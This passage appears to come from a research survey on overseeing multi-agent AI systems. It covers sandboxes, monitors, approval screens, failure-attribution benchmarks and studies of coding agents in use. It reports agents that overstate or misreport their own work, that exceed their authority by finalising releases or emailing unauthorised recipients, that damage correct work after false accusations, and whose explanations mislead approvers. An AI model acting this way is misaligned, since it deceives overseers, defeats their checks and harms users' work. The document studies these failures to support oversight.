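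The benchmark contained 313 requests, some legitimate and others dangerous, disguised or faulty. With no controls, 98.3% of the disguised attacks that could run succeeded. The four roles reduced this to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, reduced it to 7.7%. Checking the exact file before execution did not change the success rate of these attacks. With that check, however, the system blocked 90.3% of attempts to alter or misuse an approval, up from 61.3%.

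The drawback was that the sandbox refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The policy gate refused none of them. The sandbox allowed changes in fewer places than the gate did, so better configuration might avoid some of these refusals. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Tests on the real sandbox gave a similar rate, 7.6% of 66 cases, but their results often differed from the simulation's on individual cases.

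Jing also tested a simpler control, an instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action. When three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were given this instruction, 78% of their decisions on dangerous operations counted as permission. This figure includes requests for confirmation, on the assumption that an agent working alone might grant its own request, so it overstates the risk when a person answers those requests. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same decision in all five repeats of a case only 49–71% of the time, depending on the model.

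The audit log accidentally lost entries when more than one process wrote to it at once. With two processes, 9.7% of the entries disappeared, and with eight, 31.3% did. A lock that made the processes take turns stopped the losses in later tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing found this defect and three others by running the system rather than by reviewing its design.

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the roles more strictly and used far more resources to do so. A controller assigns a coding task, a worker writes the code, and a reviewer judges the code but cannot edit it. Only a separate program can record that a stage is complete, and it rejects any report whose identifiers do not match the current task, stage and exact version of the code.

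The trial used 20 real software problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. An agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of the 19 that the researchers could score, and the full LoopSkill system solved 7 of 19. None of those 19 LoopSkill runs completed the system's own sign-off, so the 7 correct patches remained unapproved.

Eight of the 19 runs stopped because a report did not correctly identify the code or meet the required format, and another six failed while setting up identities and tasks. The models had to copy identifiers and choose among several kinds of file fingerprint, which ordinary software can do without error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues recommend moving that work into software and leaving the models to write and judge code.

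The trial measured the drawbacks of these controls but not their benefits, because it did not record how often the controls would accept a bad report. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory because they cut the number of runs from a planned 140 to 60 after seeing some results. A longer time limit might have helped LoopSkill.

A third design provided much of the protection with smaller drawbacks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. Suppose a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to email a report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but earlier steps put raw invoice rows in the report. The monitor checks where the report's contents came from against the user's restriction and can block the email.

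In 120 runs with malicious content, one small model carried out forbidden actions 52 times without the monitor and 6 times with it. For another model, the number fell from 58 to 7. In 120 legitimate runs each, the first model finished 104 tasks without the monitor and 100 with it, and the second finished 110 without it and 106 with it. These results are for a monitor that receives a record of every relevant event. When the researchers withheld some records and blocked every uncertain action, only 77% of legitimate tasks finished.

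### People at the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests by an agent. Each person saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
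| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing people more of the relevant facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the combined effect seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by 7.9 points after adjustment, but with only 20 people per display the difference could be chance (the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more). When a violation depended on several linked steps, people using either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

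The volunteers knew their task was to review requests, and half of the requests were bad. An approver who sees one bad payment a month may pay less attention. The stated effect of each request was always correct, so the study does not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge the answers of an agent that searches the web. In one study with 12 participants, people recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with citations, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this ranking is tentative. Participants spent about five to nine minutes on each wrong answer. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

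In a second study, with 12 other people, the researchers linked a checklist to the underlying evidence. The checklist made reviews slightly faster but barely changed accuracy. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The checklist repeated the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues instead took their statements from records that the agent could not write.

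An agent's explanation can mislead an approver even when the display also shows the true action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an approver that always believed the explanation. Showing the true action beside the explanation did not protect this approver, but removing the explanation did. The simulated approver is an extreme case, but removing the explanation takes little effort.

People also respond strongly to visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty code when they saw a check fail, but they often missed the defect and remained confident when it passed the available checks. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In the supplier case, the treasurer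 saw only green ticks. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) likewise found that many of their 303 participants were susceptible to deception through an agent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

### Asking less often

If frequent requests tire people out, a system could ask about fewer actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of deciding which actions to ask about. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

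| Who decided | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Requests shown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred doubtful actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules that the person had written | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that then went ahead.

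The arrangement with a model shows even more clearly that the protection failed at the participants' approval. The model referred all seven actions beyond the task to the participants, along with three that the task required. Participants approved the seven actions 46% of the time. If the system had refused everything the model referred, it would have blocked all seven, but also the three legitimate actions.

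Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because Yan classified actions by the assigned task, not by what each person wanted, and someone may be happy to have a lounge pass they did not ask for. Some participants joined the standing-rules group without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's result differed reliably only from that of the people who decided on every action individually. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

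*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected them. Stopping bad requests before they reach a person may therefore be more productive than training the person to spot them.

### Who should approve, refuse and overrule

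The case for fixed rules is strongest where a company can state a condition in advance and check it against an independent record. For a changed bank account, software can check that the phone carrier's log shows a call to the known number, that the call came after the change request, and that the approval covers the exact account and amount. No agent should be able to waive a failed check. The checker in the dossier experiment worked only because somebody had already described the defects, so when a reviewer finds a new kind of defect, the company should add a rule for it where possible.

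Agents are better suited to looking for problems that nobody has written a rule for, such as an odd phrase in a supplier's email. The company should use planted defects to test whether a given model can find such problems, and give the agent's approval little weight until the model passes.

An objection can still be useful, so a reviewing agent can reasonably be allowed to hold a payment and refer it to someone. It should name the record that prompted the objection or the one that is missing. Holds also have drawbacks, as LoopSkill demonstrated, so the company should count the sound payments that an agent delays. A right of refusal does little good if the agent defers to a more senior one.

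Letting an agent replace a decision calls for more caution than letting it put one on hold. Ali's results support letting an agent replace a decision when software can confirm both the breach and the repair. Broader powers make sense where many decisions are poor even though the rules permit them, and tests have shown that the reviewer improves them. In the supplier case, a reviewing agent could stop a payment because the log contains no call, but it should not choose another account to pay.

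People should decide what the requirement is, which exceptions to allow, and what to do when evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, instead of blocking them all. The approval screen should show the original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect, but not the agent's argument for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and linked 31 of them to approval requests that showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

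The number of cases matters as much as the display. Reviewing forty payments at 33 seconds each would take the treasurer 22 minutes. With only ten minutes, the treasurer would have 15 seconds for each payment. The volunteers who saw only a short description spent about that long on each request, and they approved 55% of the unsafe ones.

Somebody must also be able to overrule a fixed rule, for example when a supplier confirms a new account in person. None of these experiments compared ways of doing this. The principle of separation of duties suggests that a named person who did not propose the payment should make the exception, using a permission that covers only that payment and records the reason. If the same reason keeps coming up, the company should change the rule.

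## Benchmarks: finding the agent that caused an error

When bad work gets past every reviewer, the company has to find out what to fix. The record of one failed run can contain hundreds of steps by several agents, and an expert may need half an hour or more to read it. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to identify the agent and step at fault from the record, a task they call failure attribution.

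### An invented figure and a checker that missed it

Most of this research looks for the decisive error. Its formal definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, let the later ones follow from the correction, and call the new run τ′. Step t is a decisive error if

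Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Suppose a research agent invents a sales figure at step 3, a checking agent approves it at step 5, and the finished report is wrong. The report would have been right if the research agent had given the true figure at step 3, or if the checking agent had rejected the invented one at step 5, because the research agent would then have had to look it up. Both steps therefore meet the definition. In such cases Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest step, so they attribute the error to the research agent.

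This answer assumes that only one agent acts at a time, although some coding tools run many workers in parallel. It also assumes that someone can say what the correct action would have been, and that the later steps go well once the mistake is corrected, since the definition has them "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". In a real rerun, another agent might misread the correct figure and the report would still be wrong. Who&When's annotators did not rerun anything, so their labels are expert judgements about what would have happened.

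In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a different target for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step from which every feasible continuation fails. After step 3, the report could still have come out right, because an agent explicitly assigned to catch such errors had yet to look at it. That chance disappeared at step 5, so they would blame the checker. Without a checker, they would blame the research agent.

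Taken literally, the test of inevitability would put the blame on the last agent in almost any run, because the agent that sends out the report could also have noticed the invented figure. Chen and colleagues avoid this by counting a missed chance to recover only if the agent's role included checking and correcting, so their labels depend on roles as well as on events. In the supplier case, the checking agent's job was to look up a field, and it did so correctly, so the agent that set the field to true would probably get the blame.

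A company that uses only one of these rules can misread its failures. Suppose the research agent invents a figure in 20 of every 100 reports and the checker misses 2 of those 20 figures. Both agents made an error in each of the two failed runs, but under one rule both failures count against the research agent, and under the other both count against the checker. Neither count shows that the research agent invents figures in 20% of reports or that the checker misses 10% of the invented figures. The other 18 invented figures are in the records of successful runs, which these benchmarks leave out.

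### Three reviewers and a bad release

The idea of a decisive error is also hard to apply when an action receives more approvals than it needs. Suppose three reviewers approve a bad software release and the rules require only two approvals. If any one of them had refused, the release would still have gone ahead. No single approval was decisive, but it would be strange to conclude that the reviewers had no part in the release.

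Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by making responsibility a matter of degree. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before one person's act becomes critical to the outcome. That person's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became critical, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

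If the release needed all three approvals, any one reviewer could have stopped it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it needed only two, one other reviewer would have had to refuse before a given approval became critical, so each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees need not add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they do not behave like probabilities.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a fixed total among the participants. Here, each reviewer's share is the fraction of all possible orderings of the reviewers in which their approval completes the required number. That approval is the last one if three are required and the second if two are required. Three reviewers can be ordered in six ways, and each reviewer comes last in two of them and second in two, so each reviewer's share is 1/3 under both rules.

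| Measure | Three approvals needed | Two approvals enough | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | How close did this reviewer's approval come to deciding the outcome by itself? |
| Shapley share | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | How much of a fixed total, such as the cost of the failure, falls to this reviewer? |

The difference matters if a company attaches consequences to approvals. Suppose it adds a fourth reviewer whose approval is also necessary. Each reviewer could still have stopped the release alone, so the degree of responsibility stays at 1, but the Shapley share falls to 1/4. If the company charged reviewers their Shapley shares of any loss, each extra reviewer would give the others less reason to check carefully.

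The two measures can also disagree about a minor participant. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support the winner. The first voter's degree is 1. The second voter's is 1/2, because the 3 votes would become critical if the first voter split the 8 evenly. The Shapley shares are 1 and 0, because the 8 votes decide the result whichever voter is added first. If the first voter could not split the block, the second voter's degree would also be 0, so someone has to decide which alternatives were possible before calculating anything.

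Neither measure depends on what the reviewers knew. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does. It is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates it with ten marksmen. One of them fires the fatal shot, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

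In the release case, suppose all three approvals were necessary and each reviewer had good grounds to believe that one release in fifty was bad. Each reviewer then has a responsibility of 1 for the bad release but a degree of blame of only 1/50. A reviewer who never opened the code might have held the same belief and would get the same low figure, so a company would want to calculate blame from what a careful reviewer would have known.

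### What models can find in a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of them, each for a particular question. People designed the other, Magentic-One, which is a team of five agents. The tasks were questions for a general assistant with access to the web and files. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs.

Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the much longer Magentic-One logs, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%.

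Later methods do much better, mostly by organising the log before asking a model what caused the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and traces its information back through earlier steps. A model marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces a shortlist of up to four steps. The model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed, again without rerunning it.

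The method found the exact step at fault in 50.0% of failures in automatically built systems and 32.8% of failures in Magentic-One. On the Magentic-One logs, it beat the best earlier result by 3.45 percentage points, or two of the 58 logs. It also contains rules for dividing fault between, for example, the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out. Some of its success may therefore come from matching the labellers' conventions, and that part would not carry over to a benchmark whose labellers blame the checker.

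In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) link steps through handoffs between agents and through numbers and names that recur. Their program gives the model the linked steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. They also reran ten earlier methods with the same models, which makes the comparison fairer than one using figures copied from different papers. Their method was the most accurate in all four main tests at finding the exact step that caused the error, and it used the fewest tokens.

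They also tested it on *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which has 1,140 naturally occurring failures reviewed by people. These runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The best accuracy in identifying the exact step was 23.6%, and only 36.2% of the answers were within five steps of the labelled step.

| Method and failures tested | Correct agent | Correct step | Model saw the reference answer |
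|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 184 from Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% | In half of the tests |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 from TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues, 58 from Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% | No |
| Liao and colleagues, 126 from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% | No |
| Luo and colleagues, 184 from Who&When | 66.3% | 46.7% | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues, 1,140 from *LongRCA Bench* | 52.3% | 23.6% | No |

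Liao and colleagues' method found the step in 82 of the 184 Who&When failures, if their two results are combined. Luo and colleagues' method found it in 86, but had the advantage of being given the right answer to each task, so neither method is clearly better. A company investigating a failed job often doesn't have the right answer. In TraceElephant, withholding the answer reduced accuracy in finding the step from 30.3% to 26.1%.

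In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) present a system that checks for errors before identifying which agents made them. For each type of error on a list, it determines whether the whole log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made such an error. It can then name more than one agent as responsible. This suits errors that no single agent's log reveals, such as two agents working from inconsistent figures. Qiao and colleagues report that the system outperforms earlier methods on two benchmarks, Who&When and Aegis-Bench. The labels in Aegis-Bench come from an automated process, so success there is weaker evidence than agreement with experts.

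On very long logs, models may also stop searching too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) used 50 failures with a median record length of 286,000 tokens. A procedure that made Claude Opus 4.8 keep searching raised its F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while letting it continue passively raised the score only to 0.479. Agents in OverclaimBench similarly left files unread.

### Keeping what each agent was shown

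The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this missing information makes reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When. TraceElephant also records each agent's instructions, the messages and tool results it received, and a description of the whole system.

When the researchers removed these inputs and the system description, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. They report the benefit of full traces as relative improvements of 22% and 76%, which are gains of 12 and 13 percentage points. Removing only the inputs reduced accuracy on the step to 19%, so the inputs accounted for most of the gain there.

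In the supplier case, a log of outputs would show that an agent set the field to true. It would not show whether the agent had ignored an instruction to wait for a phone call or had never received one. The first would call for a change to the agent, and the second for a change to its instructions. An audit trail therefore has to keep what each agent was shown if it is to help with repairs. (Whether anything is missing from the trail is a separate matter, which depends on independent records.)

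TraceElephant also lets an investigator rerun a failed job. The software replays the job up to a suspect step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and monitors the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred from 30.3% to 33.3%, but hardly affected accuracy in identifying the agent that caused it.

The researchers stop the replay after three steps, partly because chance increasingly affects later steps. They had also found that correcting a step often did not guarantee success, because many failures came from the design of the system. The replay can therefore show that an agent behaves better after a correction, but not that the job would have succeeded, which the definition of a decisive error requires.

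Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. Accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible problems until much later, when other agents have to deal with its consequences.

### When agents accept blame for errors they did not make

An investigator could also ask the agents. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when they are wrongly blamed. In each of the 365 tasks in their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, an agent has correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session. It then reads a false claim, in a message, a project file or some other source, that this work caused a later problem.

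The agent can find the reasons for the existing work in its files, but it cannot access the facts that would disprove the accusation, which may be on an outside provider's dashboard, for instance. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. After each run, software replayed later events, such as connections to a website, to check whether the agent had broken anything. Another language model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 85% of the runs the experts audited.

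| Model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that the site needed one for secure connections, but it deleted the setting anyway and cut those connections off. Claude Opus 5 accepted blame much less often, but in 59% of the runs where it did damage, it cited the evidence that its work was right before undoing it.

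A confession is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent agents confess more often. Suppose five agents worked on a failed job, one of them caused the error, and an investigator accuses one at random. Suppose a guilty agent would confess 90% of the time (an invented figure). If innocent agents confess 41% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, an agent that confesses is guilty only 35% of the time. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 3.5%, an agent that confesses is guilty 86% of the time. An investigator who accused all five GPT-5.6 Sol agents should expect one or two false confessions.

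CAVE-Bench deliberately prevents agents from checking the accusation, so false confessions should be rarer where agents can check. Their frequency also varies with the software around the model. Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another coding tool.

In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted incomplete work. Nobody had accused those agents of anything, and they were describing gaps in work they had just done. A company can therefore reasonably give more weight to an admission an agent volunteers than to one it makes after an accusation. In either case, the company should use the records to decide whether the admission is true.

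Accusing an agent while it can still change its work may also destroy evidence. It would be safer to copy the files first, remove the agent's permission to edit them, and then ask what happened without suggesting an answer. Automated attribution makes these precautions more urgent. If a program blames the wrong agent in a third of cases and tells each agent it blames to repair its mistake, a third of those instructions are false accusations of the kind CAVE-Bench tests.

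Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 agents that were falsely accused of errors. Without safeguards, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. An instruction to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. The rate was 11.9% with software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again, and 10.8% with a version that blocked them only when the agent appeared to be confessing falsely or ignoring evidence. Because every accusation was false, the experiment does not show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from repairing a real fault.

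### Disputed labels

The accuracy figures for attribution rest on the assumption that each failure has one culprit and that the labellers found it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately examined every step of 289 logs and marked any they judged to have contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one.

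Some of these disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it can reasonably start by writing code. A written acceptance standard could settle some of these disputes if it specified the method as well as the result.

The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures probably overstate disagreement about the most important step. Chen and colleagues asked labellers to choose one step and one agent. Agreement between their first answers was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Who&When, the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels and discussed these until they agreed, but the published labels don't show where they had been unsure.

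In and colleagues argue that unsuitable benchmarks, rather than weak models, explain most of the poor results in earlier work. They had models rank the suspect steps and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the steps marked by most experts nearer the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of the hand-designed system, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. That is well above chance, but low enough that the models' own errors could also be a substantial part of the problem. Combining models from different developers raised the score to about 0.50.

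An investigator would learn more from a ranking of suspect steps, with a reason for each, than from a single name. A person could then check the top few steps against the records. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their method's answers lead to successful repairs. Such a test would also depend less on whose label is right.

### Why the culprit in the log may not be the one to answer

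Even a perfect reading of the logs would not settle who should answer for a failure. In the supplier case, the agent that set the field, the compliance agent, the treasurer and the person who chose the criterion could each have prevented the loss, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value would divide the loss equally among them if each one's part was necessary for it, whether or not the treasurer had time to look.

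If the log reader names an agent, its operator can repair that agent. To decide who should be held accountable, the company also needs information that the run's log doesn't contain: who had the authority to set the criterion, who had agreed to be accountable for supplier payments, and what each person could reasonably have found out.

The choice of attribution rule can also shift blame between firms. Suppose one firm supplies the worker agent and another the checker. The invented sales figure counts against the first firm under the Who&When rule and against the second under the TraceElephant rule. If fees or penalties depend on the result, each firm will prefer the rule that puts the other at fault. The principal should write the same rule into both contracts before the work starts, and have someone other than the two firms apply it.

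## Observation of agents and approvers in use

Attribution benchmarks start from runs already marked as failures. In everyday work, someone first has to notice the failure, and may have little to go on except an agent's report that the job is done. Public logs of real programming sessions give some idea of how often such reports are wrong.

### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a large set of logs from developers of public projects who installed a tool that records their sessions with coding agents. The logs include the prompts, the agents' actions and the code the developers finally kept. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions. The developers all chose to publish their logs, so early adopters are over-represented and companies' private code is missing.

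*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from an earlier version of SWE-chat and a second public source. It looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A language model extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass with the same model kept the 16,118 that the quoted evidence supported. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

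In 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. The most common problem, at 38.33%, was breaking an explicit instruction, for example by marking a task as done when the developer had told the agent to wait for approval. Some episodes involved both problems.

Few episodes did lasting damage. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% the developer lost only effort and trust, and that 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had exceeded its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. Damage was low partly because developers were paying attention. In the 1,504 episodes with a resolution recorded in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3%, and in 91% it did so after the developer objected.

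Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while misreporting made up a growing share of episodes. That share also rose in editor and command-line sessions taken separately, but neither rise was statistically significant. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes on the command line and 20.4% in editors, so the growing number of command-line sessions may explain part of the overall rise.

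### What the false reports claimed

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, began with 1,221 of these misreporting episodes from SWE-chat. They kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. An admission alone would be weak evidence, since some agents in CAVE-Bench often accepted blame for errors they had not made, so the researchers compared each disputed claim with the session's record of commands, files and results. They classified 339 claims and left another 56 unresolved because the records were inconclusive.

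They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support. The term is broader than "overclaim" because it covers wrong counts and unproven explanations as well as claims of work the agent never did.

| Type of unfaithful claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch, so the pull request never received them |
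| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback, although no test had isolated that component |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

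(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one fault.)

In 110 of the overstated successes, agents claimed the work was complete when a required part was missing, and in 71 they promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle. In another 56, they treated a partial check as proof that the whole thing worked. In one of these 56 cases, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a simulated client. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

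The test in that case was real and it passed, so the report would have met an acceptance standard that requires only "evidence of a passing test". Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. An accurate report on the plugin would have said that it started with a simulated client and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. The researchers have not tested whether reports in this form help people make better decisions.

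Clearing up a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking time, so they understate how long users spent.

All 339 claims came from complaints. To find out how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers also examined one report from each of 435 randomly sampled sessions. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. These rates are not comparable with those in OverclaimBench, which come from long file reviews and use a different definition of a misleading report.

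### Checking the reports with a model

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the session up to that point. The detector includes guidance based on the types of false claim they had found. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. About 484 of these claims were unfaithful, as calculated from the published accuracy figures.

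| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Average F1 over the two classes | 93.1% | 80.4% |

By these figures, about 20% of all claims were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those that FaithDetector did not flag. To get that improvement, a person would have to check the 463 flagged claims, roughly one in five of the total.

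The test probably overstates the detector's accuracy, because the same researchers wrote its guidance and the labels it was scored against. They acknowledge that the two may share errors. Some of the false alarms were also matters of judgement. In one, an agent had reported that installing some packages created a file, which is the normal result of a successful installation. FaithDetector flagged the report because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

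### Ten PASS entries

An unchecked report can do more harm when other agents treat it as an audit record. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines AITRAP, a running platform on which 19 agents work on shared problems. A coordinating agent repairs faults in the platform, checks its own repairs and announces the results to the other agents, often with the word "PASS". The researchers identified ten claims that a particular change had been made to a particular file, and searched the code for each change. Four of the ten changes were not in the file named.

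The paper's breakdown of the ten cases contains no confirmed example of a repair that nobody made. Of the four that appear to be missing repairs, two had the code in a different file, and one had it in a file with the right name in a different directory. In the fourth, the code was in the area searched, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce the reason for their original verdict.

A second check is even harder to interpret. It failed three claims of repair because the file had not changed since the announcement, but an honest agent would normally make the repair before announcing it.

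Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such entries are wrong. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei point out that they checked every claim of this kind on the platform, in which case the 40% describes only that platform over six weeks. The researchers also operate the announcing agent and did the checking themselves, and they checked only whether the code was present, not whether it worked.

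The study shows that a PASS entry can point to the wrong file. The researchers also could not reproduce one verdict, which shows that anyone re-checking a verdict needs an audit trail that records the exact rule applied to each case.

### A breach that no single email reveals

With enough effort, a reader could check each of these reports against the code or the session record. But *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) describes a breach that a reviewer cannot find by reading any one piece of the agent's work. The deployment was simulated, with a fictional Hong Kong asset manager, 415 invented contact records and an email tool that logged messages without sending them.

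The agent had to send quarterly performance updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 of the contacts qualified. During the job, a simulated manager sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but none told it to ignore a condition.

When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, it contacted someone outside the authorised group in 4 of 15 runs. When they said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, it did so in 13 of 15. In the worst run it wrote to 220 people, of whom 131 had given no demonstrable consent. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first result, which comes from a test with only three messages from the manager. It also puts the share without consent at 94%, although 131 out of 220 is 60%.)

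Every email was well written and had the right figures in it. Let A be the set of people the agent was authorised to contact and C the set it did contact. The breach is that

C \ A ≠ ∅,

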